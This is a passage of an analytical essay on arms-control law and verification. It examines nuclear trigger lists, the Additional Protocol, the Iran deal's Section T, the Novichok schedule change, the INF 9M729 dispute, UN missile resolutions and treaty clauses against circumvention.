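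The deal's supporters never claimed that the limits alone would prevent this. The deal also required Iran to report more of its nuclear activities and gave inspectors timely access to undeclared sites. The stockpile cap helped because a secret plant without enriched uranium would have to start from natural uranium, so it would need to be larger and would be easier to find. This argument was fairly strong while inspectors could account for Iran's uranium, but it is much weaker now. A plant that starts with uranium enriched to 60 per cent can be small, and the IAEA can no longer verify where that uranium is.

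## Judging by list: named items and activities

A state building a hidden centrifuge plant has to buy abroad any specialised parts it cannot make, which gives another government a chance to stop the sale. A customs officer looking at a crate of valves cannot judge whether they would materially advance a bomb programme, but can compare them with a description on a list. Specialists have already decided that valves of that description matter, so nobody has to argue the point again for each crate.

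Some lists ban whatever they name. More often a match only obliges somebody to report the item, or to accept inspectors before receiving it.

### "Especially designed or prepared"

Article III.2 of the NPT governs exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissile material. The treaty does not define the phrase, and a supplier that read it narrowly could win orders away from stricter competitors. Fifteen supplier states therefore met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what the phrase covered. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, they also wanted export conditions that would allow "fair commercial competition".

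Their list became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. The list does not ban the goods. A country may import a centrifuge as long as inspectors can account for the uranium that goes through it.

The committee's decisions are not legally binding, and each member applies the list through its own export laws. In a paper of March 2026, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), the committee says it "essentially contributes to the interpretation" of Article III.2. This is probably a fair description of practice, but it is weaker as a legal claim, because the committee has only 39 members and the Vienna Convention gives special weight only to interpretations on which all parties to a treaty agree. Several NPT review conferences have referred to the committee's work, which strengthens the claim somewhat.

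A second body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting in 1975 after India tested a nuclear device. It published a similar Trigger List in 1978 and tightened the conditions for supplying listed items in 1992. Its members now supply them to a state without nuclear weapons only if safeguards cover all of that state's nuclear activities, with narrow exceptions.

The lists still use the treaty's phrase. The entry for reactor pumps in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), for example, covers pumps "especially designed or prepared" for circulating the coolant. An official can learn from the entry roughly what kinds of pump the suppliers had in mind, but still has to decide whether the pump on the order form was made for a reactor.

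### Ordinary goods that fit the description

Many of these goods have other uses. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Especially Designed or Prepared (EDP)*, a guide for staff who handle such equipment, uses the example of a standard industrial valve. As sold, the valve suits many non-nuclear jobs and is not a Trigger List item. Once somebody modifies it so that it is useful only in a uranium enrichment plant, it is "especially prepared" and the controls apply. Even an unmodified catalogue item may qualify if it meets a customer's specifications for a particular nuclear use.

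The guide also gives the example of a trash can made to fit an awkward corner of a reactor building. The can is especially designed, but it does not count because it has no part in processing, using or producing fissile material.

Graphite is harder to judge by list because some reactors and other industries use very pure graphite, and nobody needs to modify it to move it from one use to the other. The suppliers' list sets a minimum purity and density, but covers graphite that meets them only if it is for use in a reactor. The exporting government determines whether it is. The list can therefore cover a shipment for a reactor but not a physically identical shipment for a factory.

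In Britain, whether an item is listed affects how long its sale takes. According to the UK government's *Exporting items on the 'Trigger List'*, some nuclear-related goods, such as graphite, always need an export licence but are on the Trigger List only in certain quantities and for certain uses. If the graphite is for a reactor, the importing country's government must also give formal assurances, including one that the item will not be used in a nuclear weapon. Most exporters should allow four months to obtain these assurances.

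Nuclear suppliers use technical descriptions to limit which items are controlled, then apply a purpose test to the items that remain. They have recently extended their use of the purpose test. The Zangger Committee clarified in 2020 that its controls do not cover graphite intended for uses outside reactors, and in November 2025 it clarified the same for heavy water, another reactor material. This spares honest manufacturers some paperwork, but it also gives dishonest buyers a reason to falsely name a factory as the customer.

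### Which research a state must declare

Trigger lists mainly cover trade in goods and related know-how. After inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden before 1991, the IAEA also wanted to know what research states were doing at home. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol, is a template for a second agreement between the agency and a state that already has safeguards. A state that accepts it must describe its government-backed research and development related to the nuclear fuel cycle and say where it takes place, even if the work involves no nuclear material.

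Article 18 of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol defines nuclear fuel cycle-related research and development as activities "specifically related to any process or system development aspect" of seven listed subjects, including enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors and reprocessing. It exempts "theoretical or basic scientific research" and work on medical, agricultural and certain other applications.

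The protocol does not define basic research. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exempts basic research from its technology controls, describes it as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". That definition does not govern the protocol, but it is a sensible guide.

A government might pay a university group to study how lasers could separate the isotopes of a metal that hospitals use. Separating isotopes of other elements can be closely related to enriching uranium, as the suppliers acknowledge in their guidelines, so the definition could realistically be hard to apply to this research.

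| What the group does | Must the state declare it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Measures how the metal's atoms absorb light | No | It is basic scientific research |
| Builds equipment to separate the metal's isotopes for hospitals | Probably not | The application is medical and the metal is not nuclear material |
| Calculates whether the method could work on uranium at all | Unclear | The work is theoretical, but its subject is enrichment |
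| Designs a version of the equipment for uranium, without using any | Yes | It is specifically related to developing an enrichment process |

By the time the group designs the uranium version, it may have solved most of the engineering problems while working on the hospital version, which the state never had to declare. Yet the state would have to declare a project it funded to make a slightly better centrifuge bearing, even if the bearing saved its enrichment programme only a week. Replacing "specifically" with "materially" would make the duty to declare depend on the research's effect instead of its subject. An official can determine the subject far more easily, and without knowing whether the government wants a bomb.

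The definition can be fairly broad because states need only provide a description and an address. They must submit the first declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and update it each May. Private research is covered only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of nuclear waste, and for that the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to inform the agency. Inspectors may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". They can ask to visit a declared laboratory to resolve a question or an inconsistency, normally with at least 24 hours' notice and after giving the state an opportunity to explain.

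A separate annex lists fifteen kinds of manufacturing and construction that a state must report, such as assembling centrifuges. Neither the annex nor the research definition mentions weaponisation. If physicists study how to detonate a bomb and use no nuclear material, their work is not research on the fuel cycle, and the protocol does not require the state to declare it. ElBaradei pointed to this gap in 2005, during the investigation of Iran.

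### Section T of the Iran deal

The governments that negotiated the 2015 deal with Iran tried to close that gap for one country. In Section T of the deal's first annex, Iran agreed not to engage in four kinds of activity that could contribute to designing a nuclear explosive device. Broadly, it agreed not to design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate such devices, certain systems for detonating explosives, certain instruments for observing explosions, or neutron sources driven by explosives.

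For these activities, the list settled the old argument over how early "manufacture" begins. Simulating a bomb is lawful on the narrow reading of Article II of the NPT, but Iran would have broken its Section T commitment by doing so, whatever stage its programme had reached.

Detonation systems and high-speed instruments also have civilian and conventional military uses. Iran could therefore work on them if the Joint Commission, a body made up of the deal's participants, approved the work for a non-nuclear purpose and the work was open to monitoring. Simulations and neutron sources had no such exemption. The ban on detonation systems and instruments covered only those suitable for a nuclear device, so the parties could still have disagreed about whether a particular system needed approval.

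Carmon and Savyon (2019) objected to the exemption in *How Iran Deceived U.S. Intelligence Community*, writing that the deal "allows Iran to develop a nuclear explosive device under certain conditions". That overstates it, because the commission could approve work only for non-nuclear purposes and the NPT still applied. A stronger objection would have been that Iranian engineers could gain useful experience from approved work.

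The larger dispute was about verification. In October 2017 the Carnegie Endowment listed problems in implementing Section T among the Trump administration's claims that Iran was not complying with the deal (the JCPOA). *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc 2017) argued in reply that opponents were really claiming that the IAEA lacked the authority or the ability to monitor the section, rather than objecting to Iran's conduct. Jarrett Blanc had worked on carrying out the deal at the State Department, so he had a stake in defending it, but his distinction between Iran's conduct and the IAEA's monitoring is sound.

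The IAEA's authority was in doubt because it was not a party to the deal. The Carnegie Endowment had explained in 2015 that the agency would verify Iran's commitments under its own legal powers, although some of the tasks went beyond what Iran and the agency had previously agreed. Those powers centre on nuclear material, and most Section T work need not involve any. Russia held that the section lay outside the agency's mandate, and Amano asked the parties for clarification. But the Security Council had asked the agency to verify Iran's nuclear-related commitments for as long as they lasted, with no exception for Section T.

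The argument for authority seems stronger, but accepting it would not have made the section easy to verify. Inspectors cannot establish that nobody in a large country is running a particular kind of simulation. The list was more useful for judging an activity once it had been discovered. If a defector or a stolen archive had revealed such a simulation, other governments would not have had to prove its purpose.

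The question mostly stopped mattering in practice when the deal broke down. From February 2021 Iran prevented the agency from doing any monitoring specific to the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The Salisbury nerve agent

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia fell ill from a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Several laboratories identified the poison, which is said to belong to a group called Novichok. The poison was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, as CBW Events noted in its coverage of the parties' 2019 conference.

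The schedules are three lists of toxic chemicals and precursors. Schedule 1 carries the strictest rules and contains mainly chemicals with little use outside weapons. The substance the attackers used was not listed, but it was still banned, because the convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is for a permitted purpose, and poisoning a former spy is not a permitted purpose. Chemistry World makes the same point about chlorine, which is also unlisted and which attackers used in Syria. No government would put chlorine on Schedule 1, because industry needs it in enormous quantities, so banning its use as a weapon requires a rule about purpose.

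Even so, the parties chose to add the Novichok agents. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), and Russia submitted its own. The parties adopted both by consensus on 27 November 2019, as the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) records. These were the first changes to the schedules. Costanzi Research reports that the amendments also added a group of carbamate nerve agents and took effect on 7 June 2020.

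The newly listed agents were already banned as weapons. Listing them meant that a state holding even a small amount for a permitted purpose, such as testing protective equipment, now had to declare it and accept inspection. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* describes the change as an update to the chemicals "banned by the treaty", a common description that could mislead. Chemistry World says the OPCW monitors holdings of Schedule 1 chemicals down to milligrams. Before 2020, a defence laboratory could keep an unlisted Novichok agent without those checks, and outsiders could not easily find out whether its purpose was really protective. In January 2020 the OPCW issued its *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* to explain the new duties.

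The Soviet Union developed these agents during the Cold War, before the convention entered into force in 1997. The schedules were therefore incomplete from the start, and the parties took more than two years to correct them after an attack exposed the omission.

### How lists age and how buyers get round them

Nuclear lists have had similar delays. The Zangger Committee did not add detailed entries for electromagnetic enrichment until April 1994, although Iraq had revived this wartime method in the 1980s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began reviewing every entry on its lists in 2009 and agreed on 53 changes in June 2013, according to *Proposal to Amend the Nuclear Non-proliferation Import and Export Control Regulations*, a paper by Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC. Any change to the group's lists needs the consent of every member.

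Quantities on a list can also become outdated. The Additional Protocol's 1997 text requires states to report exports of reactor graphite above 30 tonnes a year to any one country, while the threshold in the suppliers' 2023 guidelines is one kilogram.

Some omissions are deliberate. The Department of Energy's guide says that suppliers cannot list certain items because the descriptions are classified or would reveal sensitive technology. A buyer can also learn from a public list which goods will attract attention, and a careful buyer will order something else. The Nuclear Suppliers Group gives an example in its account of its own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). One NPT party with a secret weapons programme bought ordinary industrial goods that the group did not control and used them to build items on the Trigger List.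 The account does not name the country, but the dates and circumstances fit Iraq.

The suppliers responded in 1992 with a second list, which covers dual-use goods and gives each a narrow technical description. A buyer could get round this list too, by ordering a machine slightly below the specification. In 2004, thirty years after the first trigger list, the group added a general purpose test. This "catch-all" rule calls on members to have the legal power to control unlisted goods that are, or may be, intended for a nuclear weapons programme.

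The Nuclear Suppliers Group has never treated its Trigger List as complete and calls it illustrative. According to the IAEA's *Communication of 24 January 2017 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2017), the Zangger Committee's list also reserves each government's right to require safeguards on other items. Under the group's guidelines, sellers should not defeat the controls by shipping component parts, though the members admit that they are still looking for "a workable definition for component parts".

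| List | What happens to a listed item or activity | What happens to an unlisted one |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear trigger lists | The buyer must accept safeguards | The treaty's phrase or the catch-all rule may still cover it |
| Additional Protocol's research definition | The state must declare it | Usually nothing |
| Section T | Iran may not do it, or needs approval | Article II of the NPT applies if it amounts to manufacture |
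| Chemical schedules | The state must declare it and accept inspection | The convention still bans it as a weapon |

A gap in the list does the least harm in the chemical convention, where a new nerve agent escapes routine inspection but a general rule still makes it illegal as a weapon. A general rule alone would be hard to apply, because customs officers and laboratory managers would have to work out for themselves what it required, and many would guess wrongly or not try. With the list covering routine cases, the difficulty of proving purpose returns only for items that the specialists failed to foresee.

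Where drafters put the list also affects how easily it can be updated. The IAEA's Board can amend the Additional Protocol's lists of equipment and manufacturing activities on the advice of a group of experts, and the change takes effect four months later without needing each state's consent. States could accept this more easily because those lists only create duties to report. The definition of research is in the body of the protocol, so the Board cannot update it in the same way.

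## Permitted steps that add up to a banned capability

Lists, numerical limits and purpose tests usually apply to one activity at a time, so a state can follow the rules at every step and still end up with what the treaty bans. In the simplest case, it divides the work into steps that are each too small to count as a violation, like the 36 one-month steps in the invented treaty. Less obviously, it can use exceptions. Drafters may allow one kind of test because it serves a permitted weapon and another because it falls below a limit, and engineers can then combine what they learn from both.

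A state can develop a banned missile system largely through permitted steps because the system consists of engines, fuel tanks, guidance and a launcher, most of which have lawful uses at sea, in space or over shorter distances.

### The test-launcher exception

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. They agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or conventional, and to have none afterwards. The treaty covered ballistic missiles, which coast for most of their flight, and cruise missiles, which fly on wings like small pilotless aircraft.

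The INF Treaty did not limit missiles for ships, submarines or aircraft. Armed forces may want to test those missiles from land, so the negotiators included an exception in Article VII. Under the text published by the Reagan Library (1987), a cruise missile tested from a fixed launcher on land does not count as ground-launched if the party does not intend to base it on the ground. The launcher must stand at a test site, be used only for tests and look different from the launchers of ground-based missiles. A satellite can show whether a launcher is fixed, but not whether the missile on it will later be deployed on a ship or a lorry.

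The treaty also defined range separately for ballistic and cruise missiles. A ballistic missile's range was generally the longest distance to which its owner had tested it, while a cruise missile's was the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, even if no test had gone that far.

### The American account of the 9M729

The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty from 2014 but gave few details. On 30 November 2018 (Johnson's Russia List, *Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase*), Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had tested the missile, the 9M729. He said that Russia probably began developing it covertly by the mid-2000s and had finished a full series of flight tests by 2015 (ODNI, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*).

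According to Coats, Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Together the tests gave Russia a missile that could be launched from a ground vehicle and fly to a banned range. Russia was testing permitted cruise missiles at the same site, and Coats thought Russia had probably counted on those tests as cover.

| Test | Why it looked lawful | Why it was a breach, if Coats was right |
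|---|---|---|
| Long flight from a fixed launcher | The treaty allowed such tests for missiles meant for ships or aircraft | Russia meant this missile for use on the ground |
| Short flight from a mobile launcher | The missile flew less than 500 kilometres | The treaty counted how far the missile could fly, not how far it did |

On this account, each test already violated the treaty, so Russia had not found a real gap in it. An observer who watched either flight alone would have seen nothing clearly wrong, so the American case depended on showing that both flights used the same missile. Coats's statement contains no flight data, although he said Washington had given Moscow detailed information about the flights.

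The legal position changes if the missile began as a naval weapon. Russia Matters cites a February 2017 *New York Times* article reporting that Russia had converted its ship-launched Kalibr cruise missile for use on land. If engineers had developed the 9M729 for ships, the long flights from a fixed launcher would have been lawful at the time, and the violation would have begun only when Russia adapted the missile for the ground. To rule this out, an accuser needs to know what Russian officials intended years earlier, which is the usual difficulty with a purpose test.

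### Russia's denial and counter-charges

Russia denied any violation. In late 2016 the United States called a meeting of the treaty's commission for compliance disputes, but the two sides made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. In November 2017 Christopher Ford, by then a National Security Council official, publicly named the missile. The Russian foreign ministry replied that Russia would keep to the treaty and was open to dialogue, but it condemned American ultimatums, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*.

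Coats said Russia did not admit that the missile existed until the United States named it, and that Russia then claimed the missile could not reach banned ranges. If that claim was true, the treaty did not cover the missile, whatever launcher it used. But the claim would not explain the long flights from the fixed launcher, and Coats said Russia refused to answer questions about them.

Russia also accused the United States of three violations, which Russia Matters lists. The first concerned rocket boosters used in American tests. The treaty allowed research boosters if they were used to test something other than the boosters themselves, such as a missile-defence interceptor, and met limits on type and number. The United States could rely on that exception, although engineers who build and fly a target rocket also gain experience useful for missiles.

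Armed drones were harder to classify. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it covered ground-launched ones that deliver weapons. A long-range armed drone closely fits that definition, even if the negotiators were not thinking of aircraft that return to base.

Russia's third charge nearly mirrored the American one. The United States had installed a type of ship launcher at a missile-defence site on land. The treaty allowed cruise missiles at sea and defensive interceptors on land, but the same type of launcher could fire both, so Russia argued that the site gave the United States a banned capability. The text probably favoured the United States, because a type of launcher was banned only if it had contained, launched or been tested with a ground-launched missile. A launcher that had fired cruise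 missiles only from ships had arguably done none of these. Russia still had reason to worry about how quickly the United States could replace the interceptors with cruise missiles.

### The research the treaty left free

Article VI of the INF Treaty banned producing and flight-testing ground-launched missiles of certain ranges but did not mention research. In late 2017 the United States openly began research on such missiles in response to the Russian programme. It said this work complied with the treaty, and under the treaty's text it was right as long as nobody built or flew a missile.

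The American withdrawal from the INF Treaty took effect on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States flew a ground-launched version of the navy's Tomahawk cruise missile more than 500 kilometres, using the same family of ship launcher that Russia had complained about. The United States could test so soon more because of decades of lawful work on sea-launched missiles than because of two years of research. If a treaty bans only one way of basing a missile, a state that may keep the same missile elsewhere remains close to having the banned weapon.

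### North Korea's satellites

Space rockets raise the problem more sharply because a permitted rocket is so similar to a banned missile. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit has most of what a long-range missile needs, including large engines and the ability to drop spent stages in flight. It mainly lacks a way to bring a warhead back through the atmosphere intact, and a state can work on that separately.

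After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1718, which forbade the country to launch ballistic missiles. On 5 April 2009 North Korea launched a rocket that it said carried a satellite. If the resolution covered only missiles, North Korea could argue that it had complied. The Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2009) condemned the "launch" as a breach of Resolution 1718 and demanded that North Korea not conduct any "further launch", without settling whether the rocket was a missile.

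North Korea tested a second nuclear device that May. In Resolution 1874, adopted in June, the UN Security Council demanded that it not conduct "any launch using ballistic missile technology". Under this wording, North Korea could no longer defend a launch by saying that the rocket carried a satellite. An accuser has to show only that the rocket used ballistic missile technology, as any practical satellite rocket does. In effect, the Council banned North Korean space launches as inherently dangerous. It accepted that drawback for one country that had twice tested a nuclear device, and has never imposed such a rule on space launches generally.

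American negotiators did not get the same wording into their own agreement with North Korea. On 29 February 2012 the two governments announced, in separate statements, that North Korea would suspend long-range missile launches, nuclear tests and enrichment at its Yongbyon site, while the United States would provide 240,000 tonnes of food aid. In March North Korea announced a satellite launch. The Americans said they had warned during the talks that such a launch would end the deal, but neither statement mentioned satellites.

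North Korea launched the rocket on 13 April 2012. It broke up soon after take-off, and the agreement collapsed. Resolution 1874 already prohibited the launch, so the dispute was about a narrower promise that the two governments had added to that ban. Copying six words from the resolution would have settled what the promise covered, though North Korea might then have refused to make it.

### "Designed to be capable of"

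The Council's wording for Iran moved in the other direction. The Wisconsin Project's *What the Iran Deal Says (and Doesn't Say) about Iran's Ballistic Missiles* compares Resolution 1929, from 2010, with Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal in 2015.

| Resolution | Form of the rule | Missiles covered | Launches covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 (2010) | The Council "decides" that Iran "shall not" | Those "capable of delivering nuclear weapons" | "launches using ballistic missile technology" |
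| 2231 (2015) | Iran "is called upon" not to | Those "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons" | "launches using such ballistic missile technology" |

The first change turned an order into a request. The Council's panel of experts had concluded that Iran violated the older resolution when it launched Shahab 1 and Shahab 3 missiles in July 2012. Under the newer resolution, a similar launch could at most be inconsistent with the Council's request.

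The words "designed to be" changed what an accuser had to show. Outsiders can estimate a missile's capability from how much it can carry and how far, but whether it was designed to carry nuclear weapons also depends on what its makers intended. The day after the Council adopted Resolution 2231, Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, told parliament that Iran did not design any missiles to carry nuclear weapons, so the paragraph was "not related to us at all".

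France, Germany and Britain tried to return to a numerical test, using a benchmark from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of states that has coordinated limits on missile exports since 1987. The regime's Category I covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Five hundred kilograms is roughly the weight of a fairly simple nuclear warhead.

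In September 2022 Iran unveiled the Rezvan, a ballistic missile with a claimed range of 1,400 kilometres. According to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2022), the three governments classed it as a Category I system, so they concluded it was inherently capable of delivering nuclear weapons and fell under the resolution. Iran replied that not all states accepted the regime's definition. Russia said the Category I criteria "cannot be used" to determine what a missile was designed for.

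Russia had the stronger argument on this point. The regime's members chose the benchmark to decide which exports to treat with the most caution, and it measures only capability. If every missile above the benchmark were automatically "designed to be capable", the added words would have changed nothing, and interpreters normally assume that negotiators add words for a reason.

Zarif's reading was too narrow, because the resolution covered missiles "designed to be capable of" delivering nuclear weapons, not only those designed to deliver them. Engineers who deliberately give a missile the space and lifting power for a nuclear warhead have designed it to be capable of carrying one, even if their government has no warhead and no plan to build one. The best evidence would then be the engineers' choices, such as a nose section that makes little sense for conventional explosives. Such choices are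 harder to establish than a missile's range but easier than a government's intentions.

The word "such" in Resolution 2231 has attracted less attention, but it affects whether satellite launches are covered. Resolution 1929 referred to launches using ballistic missile technology of any kind. Resolution 2231 referred to "such" technology, which seems to mean the technology of missiles designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States argued that Iran's space rockets were covered because their technologies were "virtually identical to, and interchangeable with" those of nuclear-capable missiles. Iran answered that the paragraph did not apply to space launch vehicles. The American argument would have been straightforward under Resolution 1929, but under Resolution 2231 it also required proof that some missile with the same technology was designed to be capable of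 delivering nuclear weapons.

### The disputed return of the older resolutions

The request in Resolution 2231 lapsed in October 2023. Two years later the stricter wording returned, in the view of the UN Secretariat and most members of the Security Council. Resolution 2231 let a participant in the nuclear deal notify the Council that another was significantly failing to perform its commitments. Unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue sanctions relief, the old resolutions would apply again. Under this procedure, known as snapback, a permanent member could veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions.

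Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue sanctions relief, and a later attempt to delay the sanctions also failed. AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025) quotes a UN note saying that all provisions of the six earlier resolutions "have been re-applied in the same manner" as before 2015. For governments that accept this, Iran is again under a binding order that covers missiles "capable of" delivering nuclear weapons and launches that use ballistic missile technology. Under that order, what Iran designed a missile to do no longer matters, and its satellite launches are probably unlawful.

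The three governments could not have used snapback to punish missile tests. In August 2015, Secretary of State John Kerry confirmed that the missile restrictions were "not tied to the snapback", as the Wisconsin Project notes. The governments had to base snapback on Iran's nuclear conduct, but once they did, it restored the missile ban along with the other restrictions.

Russia, China and Iran deny that any of this happened. They say Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the sanctions for good. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) sets out their arguments. The most substantial is that the deal required a complaining state to go through several rounds of dispute settlement before notifying the Council. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started that process in 2020, but the Joint Commission never met on their complaint and the later steps did not follow. These three governments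 had themselves once argued that Iran could not reduce its commitments without exhausting the same process. However, the paragraph of Resolution 2231 that creates snapback mentions only the notice and the 30-day period.

Governments now disagree about which text applies as well as what it means. Washington holds that an Iranian satellite launch breaks a binding rule, while Moscow holds that it breaks no UN rule. The Council can do little to resolve a complaint, because its sanctions committee decides by consensus and, as of September 2026, had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the expert panel, whose members the Council had never approved (Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*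 (2026)). Such a panel judged Iran's launches in 2012. The IAEA's Board voted on 9 September to refer Iran to the Council, so the Council has a new complaint to consider while its permanent members dispute whether the old sanctions are in force.

### Clauses against assembly

Drafters have tried to stop states from assembling a banned capability out of lawful parts for at least a century. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warship fleets of the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan, but not their merchant ships. A navy could have evaded the limits by having shipyards build liners ready to receive guns. Article XIV therefore forbade "preparations" in merchant ships in peacetime for installing weapons to convert them into warships (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

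The article's one exception let owners stiffen a ship's decks to carry guns of up to six inches in calibre. Merchant ships could keep this basis for light armament, but not the mountings and other fittings of a serious warship. The rule named a purpose, but it also concerned physical work that a visitor to a shipyard could see. John Salmond, the New Zealand judge who wanted a criminal attempt to be evident from the act itself, was one of the delegates, and fitting a gun mounting to a liner comes close to meeting his test.

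Other articles barred a party from turning a ship it had agreed to scrap back into a warship, building oversized warships for a country outside the treaty, or, in wartime, taking over a warship that its yards were building for someone else. Each rule was fairly clear because it dealt with a particular way of keeping warships outside the count, but together the rules covered only the methods the drafters had thought of.

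The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, took the same approach to missile parts. The shorter-range SS-20, which the treaty did not limit, used the first two stages of the SS-16, a Soviet intercontinental missile. If the Soviet Union had kept making the SS-16's third stage, it might have been able to convert SS-20s into SS-16s. The treaty text, published by The American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, therefore bars the Soviet Union from producing the SS-16 and separately bars it from producing the missile's third stage and warhead vehicle.

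SALT II also dealt well with gradual change. Each side could introduce only one new type of intercontinental missile, so both had an incentive to describe a new missile as a modified old one. The treaty treated a missile as new if, among other things, its length, diameter, launch weight or payload differed by more than five per cent from missiles flight-tested by 1 May 1979. Because the comparison was always with the missiles of that date, two successive four per cent increases in length would count as a total increase of just over eight per cent and make the missile a new type.

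These rules worked only for dangers that somebody had foreseen. For other dangers, SALT II had a general clause against circumvention. A joint draft from November 1975 already listed an article on "non-circumvention" (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *SALT Two Joint Draft Text*, 1975). In Article XII of the final treaty, each party undertook not to circumvent the treaty's provisions through any other state or in any other manner.

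A clause against circumvention can cover a combination of lawful steps that no specific rule mentions, but circumvention has no agreed definition. A state that uses an exception exactly as written can say that it is complying with the treaty, and its accuser must show that the steps together defeat what the parties agreed. Such a clause would have added little in the 9M729 dispute, because the INF Treaty already banned both kinds of test and the governments disagreed about the facts. It would have helped Russia more in the dispute over the ship launcher, where the American position depended on the treaty's exact wording.

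SALT II never entered into force, so nobody found out how much the clause prohibited. The United States had already interpreted it narrowly, assuring its NATO allies in 1979 that the clause only made explicit a duty every treaty party already has and would not disturb existing military cooperation with them.

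## Proving preparation: detection, error and deliberate silence

Whichever test a treaty uses, a state that accuses another of preparing a banned weapon has to show what the other state did. Preparation is usually harder to prove than the weapon itself. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a small team in an ordinary building may do the work leading up to it years earlier, and much of that work also has civilian uses.

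Some kinds of preparation are harder to detect than others. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on weaponisation. Production is slow and needs a few large plants that are difficult to disguise. Weaponisation is quick, small in scale and easily mistaken for conventional explosives testing, and it could take place at many military bases. Inspectors would therefore need much wider access to have the same chance of detecting it.

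### Telling military from civilian work

Jane Vaynman later studied how dual-use technology affects arms control in general. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes each technology by two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is pursuing a military or a civilian activity. It depends on the technology's physical features, how far military and civilian development overlap, how states deploy the technology and how quickly they could convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on its cost.

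If a technology has low distinguishability, other states need closer monitoring to catch a violation. Close monitoring exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology has high integration.

Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and graded each technology high or low on both features. Some grades changed over time, which made 29 episodes.

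| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 episodes, including long-range rockets since 1970. States reached agreements with varied monitoring | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. States reached many agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 episodes. States reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but not on the other three | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites since 1970. States reached almost no agreements |

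Nuclear technology is the case closest to the problem of preparation. A 1963 American intelligence estimate called the early stages of the plutonium route to a bomb "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". States accepted inspectors anyway, because a nuclear plant has little connection to the rest of a country's army and industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry, but mentioned no wider danger to their security.

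Satellites were less suitable for inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators often asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Inspections might have settled whether a spacecraft was a weapon, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

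Long-range rockets should be the best test of the theory because their grade changed, but spy satellites improved within a few years of that change. This makes it hard to separate the two effects. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union was launching satellites and missiles on similar rockets from similar pads. By the early 1970s, its missiles stood in underground silos and its space rockets had grown larger, and the superpowers agreed to limits without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between the rockets for the agreement and play down the better satellites, though Vaynman's earlier paper with Coe credited the satellites. The grade is also based on the superpowers' rockets, and other states have never found it easy to tell North Korea's satellite launches from missile tests.

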